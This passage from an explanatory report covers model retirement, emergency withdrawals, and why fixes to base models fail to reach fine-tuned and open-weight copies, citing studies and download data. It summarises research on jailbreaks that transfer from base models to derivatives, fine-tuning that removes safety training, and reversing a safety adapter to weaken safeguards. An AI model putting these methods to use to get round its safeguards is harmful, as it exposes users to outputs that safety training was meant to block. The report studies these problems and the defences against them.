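Retiring a model from ChatGPT first is understandable, since ChatGPT users can switch to another model at once, while an application built on the old model may break. But if OpenAI withdraws a model partly because its successor is safer, people who use the old model through another company's app get the safer one last. They may not know which model they are talking to, and they cannot switch to another.

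### Reasons to keep old models

Customers mainly want continuity, for the same reasons that they pin a version. Users on OpenAI's forum have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a genuine behavioral replacement", and have warned that losing an image model could spoil the look of a game. Customers also care about price. By TecAdmin's calculation, those who follow OpenAI's advice and replace GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra will pay four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, though the cheaper GPT-6 Luna may be good enough for some tasks.

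Researchers need old models to repeat experiments and compare generations. In October 2026, someone on the same forum was looking for saved outputs from a version of GPT-3.5, presumably because they could no longer generate new ones. Anthropic lists the loss to research among the downsides of retiring models, along with the loss to users who value a particular model. It also lists risks to safety and to the welfare of the models, which it thinks may find the prospect of retirement concerning.

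Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and hopes to make old ones available again one day. Preserving a model's weights doesn't expose anyone to its faults as long as nobody outside the company can use them. A provider could also give approved researchers access to a model closed to everyone else, which would meet much of the scientific need at little risk. Limiting access to researchers would not help a business that depends on the model or a person who misses talking to it.

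### Emergency withdrawal

OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. The clearest case of a sudden withdrawal came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had applied export controls to both models, which required the company to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive in the same way.

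*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the government acted on national security grounds. Anthropic believed the order stemmed from a misunderstanding, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with new safeguards. McCann reported that day that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft should follow as quickly as possible.

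No software maker could have recalled every copy of a program that quickly. But the suspension was also crude, because Anthropic had to cut off every user, including Americans, to block the foreign nationals the order covered.

Fable 5 had been available for three days, and the GPT-4o and o4-mini versions that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had been available for less than a week. These cases don't show what a provider would do about a dangerous fault in a model that businesses had built on for two years. The provider could switch that model off just as fast, but many more applications would stop working.

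## Fine-tuned models that do not inherit a fix

When a provider retires a hosted model or a developer corrects an open-weight one, the models that others have already fine-tuned from it stay the same, because each has its own weights. Unless someone updates those weights, users can remain exposed to a fault that the base model's developer fixed long ago.

### What happens when the base changes

Write W for the weights of the base and Δ for the change that tuning made to them, so that the derivative is W + Δ. When the developer corrects the base, its weights become W′, but the derivative remains W + Δ. Its owner can tune again from W′, which requires the original training data, computing time and new tests, and often a lot of programming as well. The alternative is to keep the old change and add it to the new base. If F = W′ − W is the developer's correction, then

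$$W' + \Delta = W + \Delta + F$$

Moving the old tuning to the corrected base therefore gives the same weights as adding the correction to the old derivative. This would let an owner who no longer has the training data apply F much like a software patch. The sum can be computed whenever both versions have the same layers and vocabulary, but the resulting model may not work well, because training adjusted Δ to suit W, not W′.

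In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the change that Meta's instruction tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.

| Test | Llama 3.1, untuned | With tuning from Llama 3.0 | With Meta's own 3.1 tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
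| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School science (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The combined model beat Meta's own tuning on two of the six tests, but on competition mathematics it scored little more than the tuned Llama 3.0, which got 28.8. Most of Meta's progress on that test came from the newer tuning, since adding that tuning to the old Llama 3.0 raised its score to 44.7. Developers also do much of their safety work at the tuning stage, so an owner who adds old instruction tuning to new untuned weights would miss any safety fix that the developer made in the new tuning.

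Most customers would start from a model that the developer has already tuned. Lin and colleagues also tested this case by training the tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish and transferring only the resulting change to the tuned Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the Turkish-trained Llama 3.0. The method also helped with Malagasy but made Llama 3.1 slightly worse at Sinhala.

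The addition works best when the two versions are close together. Lin and colleagues showed this with five published copies of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training. They tuned each copy on mathematics and swapped the resulting changes between copies. The last copy scored 65.5 on school mathematics before tuning and 75.5 after being tuned directly. Adding the change from the copy just before it to the untuned last copy gave a score of 77.1, but adding the change from the earliest copy gave 19.6, far worse than no tuning. The method therefore suits a small correction to a base much better than a new generation. But these tests measured mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, so a good score does not show that a safety fix survives the addition. Tuning that weakened a safeguard in W may weaken it in W′ as well.

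Even a small update to a model can make earlier fine-tuning work less well. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied language models on phones, which learn a user's habits by training an adapter, a small separate file that holds Δ. For one task, tagging films as a particular user would, they copied 19 users' adapters from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same structure. The adapters loaded, but accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower than on the old model, and 23 per cent of the answers that had been right were now wrong. Qwen3.5, the next generation, changed the layers and expanded the vocabulary, so the old adapters could not load at all.

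Chen and colleagues' solution is to train a new adapter to imitate the old personal model's answers, which kept accuracy on the film task at its earlier level. Training took 38 minutes on one phone and used 20 per cent of the battery. This is a sensible way to preserve a user's preferences, but it could be a poor way to deliver a fix, because the new adapter may also learn the old model's faults. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a way to move tuning between versions without retraining, and recommends monitoring and validating the updated models.

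### Faults that derivatives share with their base

Fixing a base model does not change the models already fine-tuned from it, so any that had the fault still have it. Some may never have had it, since fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and may happen to remove a weakness.

Evidence suggests that fine-tuned models often share their base model's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers used an automated search to find jailbreaks for several base models, then tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. Jailbreaks worked significantly better on a variant when they were found on its own base rather than on an unrelated model. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal processing intact, including the patterns that jailbreaks exploit.

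*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) complicates this for models that process images as well as text. Images that jailbroke a base model often failed on fully fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers then made random changes to the part of the base model that processes images, to imitate the many possible ways of fine-tuning it, and searched for images that worked despite those changes. These images did work on the fine-tuned models.

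If an owner tries a published attack on a derivative model and it fails, the owner may therefore have learned only that this version of the attack fails. An attacker who adapts it may still be able to exploit the weakness, and if the base model is open-weight, the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy.

### Safeguards that tuning weakens

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe than it was before, even if nobody ever finds a new fault in the base. Tuning changes the same weights that safety training set, and a customer who tunes a model to write code or summarise meetings usually has no reason to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

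In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few adversarial examples, or even on harmless data, reduced its safety. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite this as one of several studies showing that people can remove safety training cheaply. They argue that a safety evaluation of a base model is therefore weak evidence of how safe its derivatives are. Their position paper favours restricting access to the most capable models, but the point applies to any fine-tuned model.

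Recent measurements show that fine-tuning on harmful data can severely damage a model's safety. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on sets of 100 to 1,000 harmful examples and then asked them harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 10 to 18 per cent of the questions safely, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B only 2 to 5 per cent. Mixing harmful examples with ordinary training data had similar results.

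The researchers had damaged those models on purpose. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a large public store of AI models. They began with four popular base models with one to two billion parameters, which had about 2,700 tagged derivatives. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. An AI judge then scored each model's description on whether it documented the task, method, training data and safety, and they chose a varied selection from the top scorers. They kept two of the four families for the main study and added two smaller groups of models with more parameters.

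The table shows how the average derivative in each group compared with its instruction-tuned base, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the derivatives did worse.

| Base | Models averaged | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
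| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The derivatives in all four groups lost knowledge and reasoning ability, but only two groups became less resistant to harmful requests. The first row overstates the losses from tuning because one of its eight models is the plain Llama base, which never had Meta's instruction tuning. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points on harmful requests and 0.6 on cyber misuse. Six of the remaining seven models still resisted harmful requests less well than the model they were compared with, and the worst lost 14 points.

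A better safety score can also be misleading. One Qwen derivative, tuned to call functions in other software, scored 18 points higher than its base model on harmful requests but 30 points lower on harmless ones, possibly because it refused more requests of both kinds.

These results do not show how often tuning damages safety in general. Han and Takahashi point out that their selection favours well-documented models, and they deliberately included some that their makers had designed to be unsafe. Well-documented models may also be more carefully tuned, which would understate the damage, while the deliberately unsafe models would overstate it, so it is hard to say whether the averages are too high or too low. The scoring was also noisy, as the three AI judges all agreed on only 22 per cent of the answers. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence, though a loss of 14 is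 harder to dismiss.

### Repairs that do not require full retraining

Researchers have proposed several small additions that would make a model safer without repeating its safety training. The three in the table come from different experiments with different tests, so the figures show how well each worked in its own setting but cannot be used to rank them.

| | Learned prefix | Safety Direction Adapter | TRACE |
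|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, before and after | Prompts that drew a toxic answer: 99% to 12.5% on Llama-2-7B, 98% to 46% on Llama-3-8B | Average rate of unsafe answers: 49% to 41% on Llama-3.2-1B models | Unsafe answers: 80–99% to 0–6% |
| Loss of usefulness | Less fluent text | Harmless requests accepted: down 2 points on the Llama-3.2-1B models, 8 on the 27B ones | Task accuracy within 1.7 points |
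| Access required | The model under repair, and answers from a safer one | Weights of the base and the derivative | Weights of the base and the derivative |
| Who applies it | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the derivative | The provider that hosts it |

Arif and colleagues propose adding a short learned prefix to the model's input. A vendor would send the prefix to customers as a file of under 5 megabytes. In the toxicity test, a prompt failed if any of 25 answers to it was toxic. The prefix greatly reduced failures by this strict standard, although nearly half the prompts still failed on Llama-3-8B. It also made the text less fluent, and on Llama-3-8B a standard measure of how unnatural text reads rose from 8.0 to 14.4.

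Arif and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each model they repaired. A vendor could make one for its own base model, but they did not show that the same prefix would work on others' derivatives of it. Prefixes also don't accumulate the way software patches do. When the researchers averaged a prefix against toxicity with one against gender bias, the model gave toxic answers to every test prompt. Training a single prefix on both problems in turn worked better, but the model still gave toxic answers to 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 43 per cent for the prefix trained only on toxicity. A vendor that finds a second fault may therefore have to rebuild the first fix.

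Han and Takahashi designed their Safety Direction Adapter for many derivatives of one base. They give the aligned base a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the numbers inside each layer as the model finishes reading each prompt. The average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, which roughly represents the model's recognition that it should refuse. For each weight matrix A that they want to change in the derivative, they add

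$$\Delta A = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} A)$$

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that points along v, by 20 per cent when λ = 0.2, the value used for the small models. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The adapter fits any derivative with the same structure, and the derivative's owner can remove it.

On the Llama-3.2-1B models, the adapter raised resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points, to slightly above the level of Meta's instruction-tuned base. But that base was weak, and the repaired models still gave unsafe answers about 41 per cent of the time. Three of the eight models did worse overall with the adapter than without it. RESTA, an older method that adds a much larger correction to the weights, gained 5.9 points on harmful requests and made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless ones. Another method, SafetyLock, gained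 about as much as RESTA but cut the acceptance of harmless requests by 14 points. The researchers took their test prompts from the same collections they had used to find the directions, and did not test the repair against attackers who adapt to it. They warn that anyone could reverse the adapter's sign to weaken a model's safeguards.

TRACE is meant for companies that tune models on behalf of customers. The provider prepares one repair for each base model, as follows:

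1. It trains a copy of the base for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, imitating what a customer's data might do.
2. It freezes the damaged copy and trains a small adapter to make it refuse harmful requests while still doing ordinary tasks.
3. It repeats these two steps many times, so that the adapter learns to work on models with increasing amounts of damage.
4. It adds the finished adapter to each customer's tuned model, without looking at the customer's data or adjusting the adapter.

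Li and colleagues report that the adapter restored safe answers to at least 94 per cent of harmful questions in all 12 combinations of model and training data, and to 100 per cent when the customer's data had been entirely harmful. In an extreme case, with 30 passes through the harmful data, the rate was still 98.7 per cent. RESTA reached 74 per cent on one harmful dataset, but only at a strength that cut another customer's score on summarising conversations from 50 to 6.

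These results are much better than those for the Safety Direction Adapter, but the test was easier in some ways. The harmful questions were obviously harmful, and the ordinary tasks were summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, which rarely resemble dangerous requests. A customer whose model answers questions about medicines or computer security would need to know how often the adapter refuses legitimate ones. Li and colleagues leave such borderline requests, and attacks designed to defeat the adapter, to later work.

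The Safety Direction Adapter and TRACE mainly restore a tendency to refuse that tuning has weakened. They don't help with faults that don't involve refusing, such as flattering users or writing insecure code. The prefix is more flexible because it can imitate any safer model, but the vendor must already have one.

Someone who runs the derivative also has to install the prefix and the Safety Direction Adapter, so both depend on uptake, as a software patch does. Han and Takahashi envisage a library with one adapter per model family. An organisation would identify the base of the model it wanted to use, load the matching adapter and then decide whether to release the model. This could work well for an organisation that already checks the safety of its models and knows where they came from.

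### Why owners may not hear of a fix

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build applications with those models. Only 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the application builders had been able to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

| Obstacle to tracing a model's ancestry | Producers | Consumers |
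|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across several sites | 54% | 42% |
| Creators did not document the base | 40% | 45% |
| Overlapping adaptations that are hard to separate | 36% | 24% |
| No clear link from a model to its parents | 36% | 22% |

Adaptations overlap because people tune models that others have already tuned, or merge several models into one. A model three steps from its base has weights W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, and its owner may know only the person who made Δ₂. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner waits for the previous one to update, and that half then apply the fix. The fix would reach one in eight of the models at the third step. Delays and losses build up in the same way when a patch passes through several software makers.

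Records are incomplete partly because producers are short of time. Only 22 per cent of producers said they fully documented more than 80 per cent of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always hindered documentation. Producers and consumers mostly relied on a model's tags and description to confirm which base it came from. Only 24 per cent of producers and 15 per cent of consumers inspected the model itself.

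Consumers also worry little about hidden dependencies on earlier models. When Ajibode and colleagues asked for the three main risks of reusing a model, 6 per cent of consumers chose these dependencies, while 42 per cent chose performance that failed to match the claims. When both groups suspect a flaw in a parent model, they rely more on testing their own model's behaviour than on systematically identifying affected models. Testing can show that a derivative never had the fault, but an owner has to hear of the fault before testing for it. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* also gives reason to be cautious when a known attack fails.

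The researchers invited 697 producers and 1,838 consumers, but only about 7 per cent of the producers and 5 per cent of the consumers took part. People who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true share who can trace their models is probably lower.

The base model's developer has the opposite difficulty of finding the owners of fine-tuned models. Toh and Jain point out that people can tune, merge and redistribute an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, and that the developer receives no information about those derivatives. The survey's recruitment suggests that outsiders also struggle to reach these owners. Ajibode and colleagues identified 90,351 people or organisations that had published active language models on Hugging Face, but found public email addresses for only 5,981 (7 per cent).

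Hugging Face is in a better position because it runs the accounts and records which models their owners have tagged as derivatives. If a developer reported a serious fault in a base model, the site could in principle notify the owners of all the model's tagged derivatives the same day. This would take little effort and seems well worth doing. It would still miss untagged models and private models that companies keep on their own servers. People who had downloaded a derivative would also need a notice.

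Better records would help such notices reach more people. The consumers in the survey favoured a rule requiring developers to declare every model's parent models, and producers wanted compulsory version numbers and a diagram of each model's ancestry. Software makers already use a similar tool, the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and can be checked automatically. AI versions of it exist, but few people use them. Even with complete records, someone would still have to act after owners learned of a problem, as was the case when Equifax sent a vulnerability alert to 400 of its employees in 2017.

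### Tuned models that stay with the provider

A provider that tunes models for customers and keeps the weights avoids most of these difficulties. It knows which base each tuned model came from and which customer uses it. It can put a new filter in front of all of them, or add a repair such as TRACE to the weights, a step that Li and colleagues estimate would take about half a second per model. It could also repeat the tuning on the corrected base if it has kept the customer's training data and its terms allow this.

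The customer might not welcome the change, for the same reasons that customers pin a snapshot. In the TRACE experiments, average task accuracy hardly changed, but an average can hide individual losses. A provider could offer the repaired model under a new name and let customers test it first, but many would then delay switching.

Hosting also does not prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a closed model through its own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect such misuse and withdraw access, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. A provider can certainly withdraw access, but it is less certain to detect the problem, especially when a customer's data are harmless and the loss of safety is an accident. Providers would therefore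 need to test tuned models after training as well as screen the data.

As a last resort, the provider can switch the tuned model off, as OpenAI did with six fine-tuned models in October 2026. The customer then has to rebuild the application on a newer base model, which is expensive, but the service no longer exposes anyone to the old model's faults.

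## Open-weight copies that cannot be recalled

In October 2026, OpenAI could switch off six fine-tuned models because it held their weights. A developer that has published its weights doesn't have this last resort. It can correct its own copy and tell people about the fault, but the copies on other people's computers keep working as before.

### What a developer can still do

According to Toh and Jain, a host can still monitor how people use a model after release, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things with that copy and has four weaker options.

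| Action | Effect on copies already downloaded | Effect on later downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a corrected version | None until the holder replaces the old one | People who choose the new version get the fix |
| Post a warning | None unless the holder reads it and acts | Some people choose another model |
| Change the licence | Usually none, because the old terms still apply | New terms apply to copies from the developer |
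| Remove the files from the hosting site | None | The model is harder to find, unless someone has uploaded it again |

A corrected version can reach some users automatically. On Hugging Face, a developer can replace the files under an existing model name, and a program that downloads the model by name will normally get the new files. This works much like the alias of a hosted model, but a program that loads the weights from its own disk never checks for new ones. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, note that Hugging Face advises developers to pin an exact revision of the files. This is sensible because a file that changes without notice could contain malicious code. Attackers have already planted cryptocurrency-mining software in the code that loads YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. However, a program pinned to an old revision will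 not receive the corrected version.

Warnings about models are less effective than warnings about ordinary software. Programmers can use tools that check a program's components against lists of known vulnerabilities and alert them to a match. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models, so a warning on a model's web page does not reach someone who downloaded the model last year and has not looked at the page since. They suggest showing the warning when a program requests a flagged model. Many AI tools rely on the same few download functions, so a change to those functions would cover a large share of new downloads.

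A new licence has little effect on existing copies. Many developers release weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants its permissions irrevocably. A developer can put stricter terms on the next version, but people who received the old one may keep using it and passing it on. If the original licence had been more restrictive, the developer could take legal action against a company that broke its terms, but only if it could identify the company.

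Stricter terms occasionally make people change models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied how open-source projects changed the models they used, and found a recorded reason for 328 changes. Three of these were responses to a new usage policy or access restriction. In one case, a developer switched to another model to avoid a licence agreement and a download that required an approved account. The developer chose to switch to avoid this inconvenience, but was free to keep using the old copy, which had not been recalled.

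Removing a model's files from their usual source hinders people with only a casual interest, but a determined person can look for another copy. People who have the model's weights can also remove its safeguards, so a safer version does not restrain anyone who wants to misuse the model.

### Two withdrawals

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and deleted the files a few hours later. The team said in a reply on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page that it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", a test for toxic output. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

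A user called alpindale posted one of these copies on 16 April under the same Apache 2.0 licence as the original, according to the upload history on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page. The copy was still there in July 2026, more than two years later. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page for it then showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month and listed five apps on the site that used it. About ten months after the withdrawal, Microsoft's team still showed no new release among its recent activity on Hugging Face.

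Microsoft said it withdrew the model because a test had been missed, not because it had found a fault, so the copies may be no worse than other models of the time. But if the test had revealed a serious problem, Microsoft would have been just as unable to recall the copies. It acted within hours, far faster than most organisations install a patch, but the model had already spread.

The other withdrawal, of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, was much slower. The AI company Runway created the model, which generates images from written descriptions, with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. In December 2023, more than a year after the model's release, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models, contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation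 Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* summarises the findings.

This fault is hard to repair after release, since deleting an image from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Stability AI told Fortune that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that its filters kept unsafe content out of training. Filtering may have made newer versions safer, but it did not change version 1.5. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the older model, "We can't take that back", because many people already had it on their own machines.

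Eight months later, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset for future research. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution. Runway removed one of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). The Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News, which carried the same report, quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that had not been actively maintained. The company therefore did not present it as a response to the Stanford findings, though pressure over them was growing at the time.

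Runway could remove only its own page. IEEE Spectrum names another site, Civitai, that had been hosting the model, and the removal did not affect the machines that Richardson was worried about. But it inconvenienced people whose programs fetched the model from Runway's page. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others that the page was gone and told them to use something else. For programs that relied on the page, the removal worked like the retirement of a hosted model, while programs with a saved copy were unaffected.

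Both models attracted a lot of attention, which gave people a reason to save and share them. A developer that quietly withdrew a model with a few dozen downloads might leave fewer copies in circulation. But people are most likely to copy popular models, and a fault in a popular model puts more people at risk.

### Flagged models that remain in use

A hosting site can also leave a model up and mark it as unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that had such a flag in January 2026. The flags came from a database run by Protect AI, a security company that scans models on the site. Most of the flags concern unsafe files and code, not harmful answers. For example, some older file formats can contain hidden code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

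The researchers searched for these models' names in public code, software packages, fine-tuned derivatives and apps hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

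One small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those 24 had moved to a safer file format. A file-format fault is easier to fix than a behavioural one, because an owner can save the same weights in the safer format without retraining.

These figures do not measure how many people ignored a fix, because a flag means only that something may be wrong, and a developer who sees one may have no corrected version to install. The researchers also counted model names in code without running it. The model with the most references was one that Hugging Face provides for automated testing, so some of the projects were probably never exposed in live use. The totals also do not show whether developers added a model before or after Protect AI flagged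 it. On the other hand, the search missed all private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running.

Nguyen and colleagues found better evidence of risk by checking how programs in a smaller set of Python projects loaded the flagged models. In 554 places, the type of fault was relevant to the loading method, and in 553 of them the program lacked the necessary protection or had turned it off. In 261 cases, the loading function offered a protective setting that the programmer had left out or disabled, so the programmer could have reduced the risk without a new model. The administrators in Rescorla's study also had a setting that would have closed the OpenSSL hole, and almost none of them used it.

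The researchers found that none of the recurring patterns included code to check where a model came from or whether its files had changed. They suggest making the safe settings the default, so that programmers have to choose the dangerous ones deliberately. This would probably achieve more than another warning because it would protect people who never read warnings, but they would still have to update the software that loads the model.

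### How often projects change their models

Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed models over time, which helps to show whether a corrected version would replace an old one. They collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models. They compared the models and software libraries in each release with those in the next, starting from each project's first release that included a model, which gave 2,814 pairs of releases.

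| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with at least one change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements of one by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | – | 38.9% |

Projects changed their models a little over a third as often as they changed their libraries, and when they did, they usually added a model and kept the old ones. In projects where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. Additions also became more common later in a project's life.

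A library fix normally arrives as a version update, which was the most common type of library change. A corrected model with a new name has to arrive as a replacement, and the researchers found only 44 replacements, in 25 of the 2,814 pairs. Some projects maintain several series of releases at once, so the researchers also tracked 451 series separately. At most 60 of these (13 per cent) ever removed or replaced a model, compared with at least 35 per cent for libraries.

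The comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers identified each model by name, so they could not detect when a developer replaced the files under an existing name. Model makers may also publish fewer corrections than library makers, which would have left the projects with less to install. And some of the accumulated models are not used in production. About a third of the changes with a recorded reason addressed gaps in testing, often by adding a model just to check that the software ran properly.

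The researchers sorted the recorded reasons for the changes into 20 categories, none of which was a safety or security fix. Developers mostly wanted new functions, better tests or lower running costs. Eleven changes followed an update to a model or to software it depended on, twelve followed the retirement of a model or feature, and four corrected poor or inconsistent output. Developers gave no reason for more than three-quarters of all changes, so some safety fixes may have gone unrecorded. Still, there is little sign that these projects routinely replace a model because someone has found a fault in it.

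These projects were also comparatively well run, because the researchers kept only those that were active, had some popularity and published releases at regular intervals. The sample excluded abandoned projects, whose users are the least likely to receive a fix.

### Repair without the maker

One advantage of open weights is that anyone who holds them can test the model, retrain it or put a filter in front of it without asking the developer. A customer using a hosted snapshot can add a filter but must otherwise wait for the provider. This difference matters most when the developer has stopped maintaining its product. Anyone with the skill could try to repair a model that Runway no longer maintained, whereas hospitals could not patch Windows XP themselves.

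OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had started offering the largest version of WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and labelled it experimental. It published toxicity test results that same week, so customers did not have to wait for Microsoft to complete its own test. But OctoAI had a commercial interest in offering the model, so its test could not fully replace an independent one.

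Toh and Jain oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, but they accept that open weights allow independent auditing, private use and less dependence on a few providers. More people can look for faults, and some of them will be better at it than the maker. Outsiders also need the weights to apply the repairs that researchers have proposed for derivatives, such as the Safety Direction Adapter.

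Users can repair an open-weight model themselves, but many may not. A repair helps only the person who makes it unless they publish the repaired model, usually under a new name that other users must find and trust. The freedom to repair therefore lets a careful organisation protect itself better, but probably does little to increase average uptake.

Permanent copies also help researchers, who can repeat an old experiment or compare a model before and after a repair without relying on a provider to keep the earlier version. They protect users from suddenly losing a model, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5.

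Both benefits would remain even if the faulty version were no longer the easiest one to download. A developer could move it to an archive, explain the fault and make the corrected version the default. Researchers could still get the old weights, while most other people would download the new ones.

### Whether newer models displace old ones

A more hopeful argument is that old weights become harmless by themselves. AI models improve quickly, so people have good reason to switch to newer ones even if they have never heard of the fault. If most do, the faulty copies will still exist, but few people will use them.

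A simple calculation shows what this would require. Let C be the number of faulty copies in use this month, ρ the share whose users give them up each month, and n the number of new users who download the faulty version. Next month's number is then

$$C' = (1-\rho)\,C + n$$

Suppose that 100,000 copies of a model are in use and that users give up 5 per cent of them each month (ρ = 0.05). If nobody can download new copies (n = 0), about 4,600 are left after five years, and the number keeps falling towards zero. If re-uploaded copies attract 1,000 new users a month (n = 1,000), about 23,700 are left after five years, and the number settles at n/ρ, which is 20,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show that removing a model from hosting sites can be worthwhile because it reduces n, even though it does not recall existing copies. Better models also reduce the number of copies in use, by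 increasing ρ.

The available download counts suggest that old models do not disappear quickly. The WizardLM-2 copy still had 9,808 monthly downloads 27 months after Microsoft withdrew the original. Microsoft had tuned WizardLM-2 from a base model made by the French company Mistral AI, which released its own tuned version the same week in April 2024. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* showed 24,702 monthly downloads in September 2026. The withdrawn model had about two-fifths as many downloads as a very similar one that its maker still offered.

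People had better choices by then. The WizardLM-2 copy scored 52.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, according to its page. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5 in tests by Lin and colleagues. It came out three months after WizardLM-2 and is about a seventeenth of the size, which makes it much cheaper to run. The two scores may come from slightly different set-ups, but the gap is large. Some people presumably prefer WizardLM-2's writing or have built something around it.

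Developers also add old models to new software. In the projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, developers most often added bert-base-uncased, which Google released in 2018. They added it 86 times, across 34 series of releases. This can be a reasonable choice, because the model is small, well understood and good enough for many simple tasks. Developers have little reason to replace it with a newer model that may cost more and do those tasks no better.

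These download counts don't disprove the argument, because they don't measure how many people use a model. An automated system may fetch the same files many times, and a person may download a model and never run it. A count for a single month also can't show whether use is rising or falling. Both 2024 models may have already lost most of their users, and they probably account for a tiny share of all AI use today. Monthly downloads of the same models over several years, excluding automated requests, would be a much better test.

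Even a steep decline in use of the faulty version would mainly protect good-faith users, since someone who wants to exploit the fault has no reason to switch to a newer version.

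## What a fix costs when it does not reach everyone

A developer pays once to make a fix. Whoever installs it pays as well, in time and interrupted work, and the fault goes on doing harm wherever the fix has not arrived. Suppose that a fault affects N deployments, each of them a separate machine or application that uses the faulty program or model. The full cost of dealing with the fault, up to day T, is

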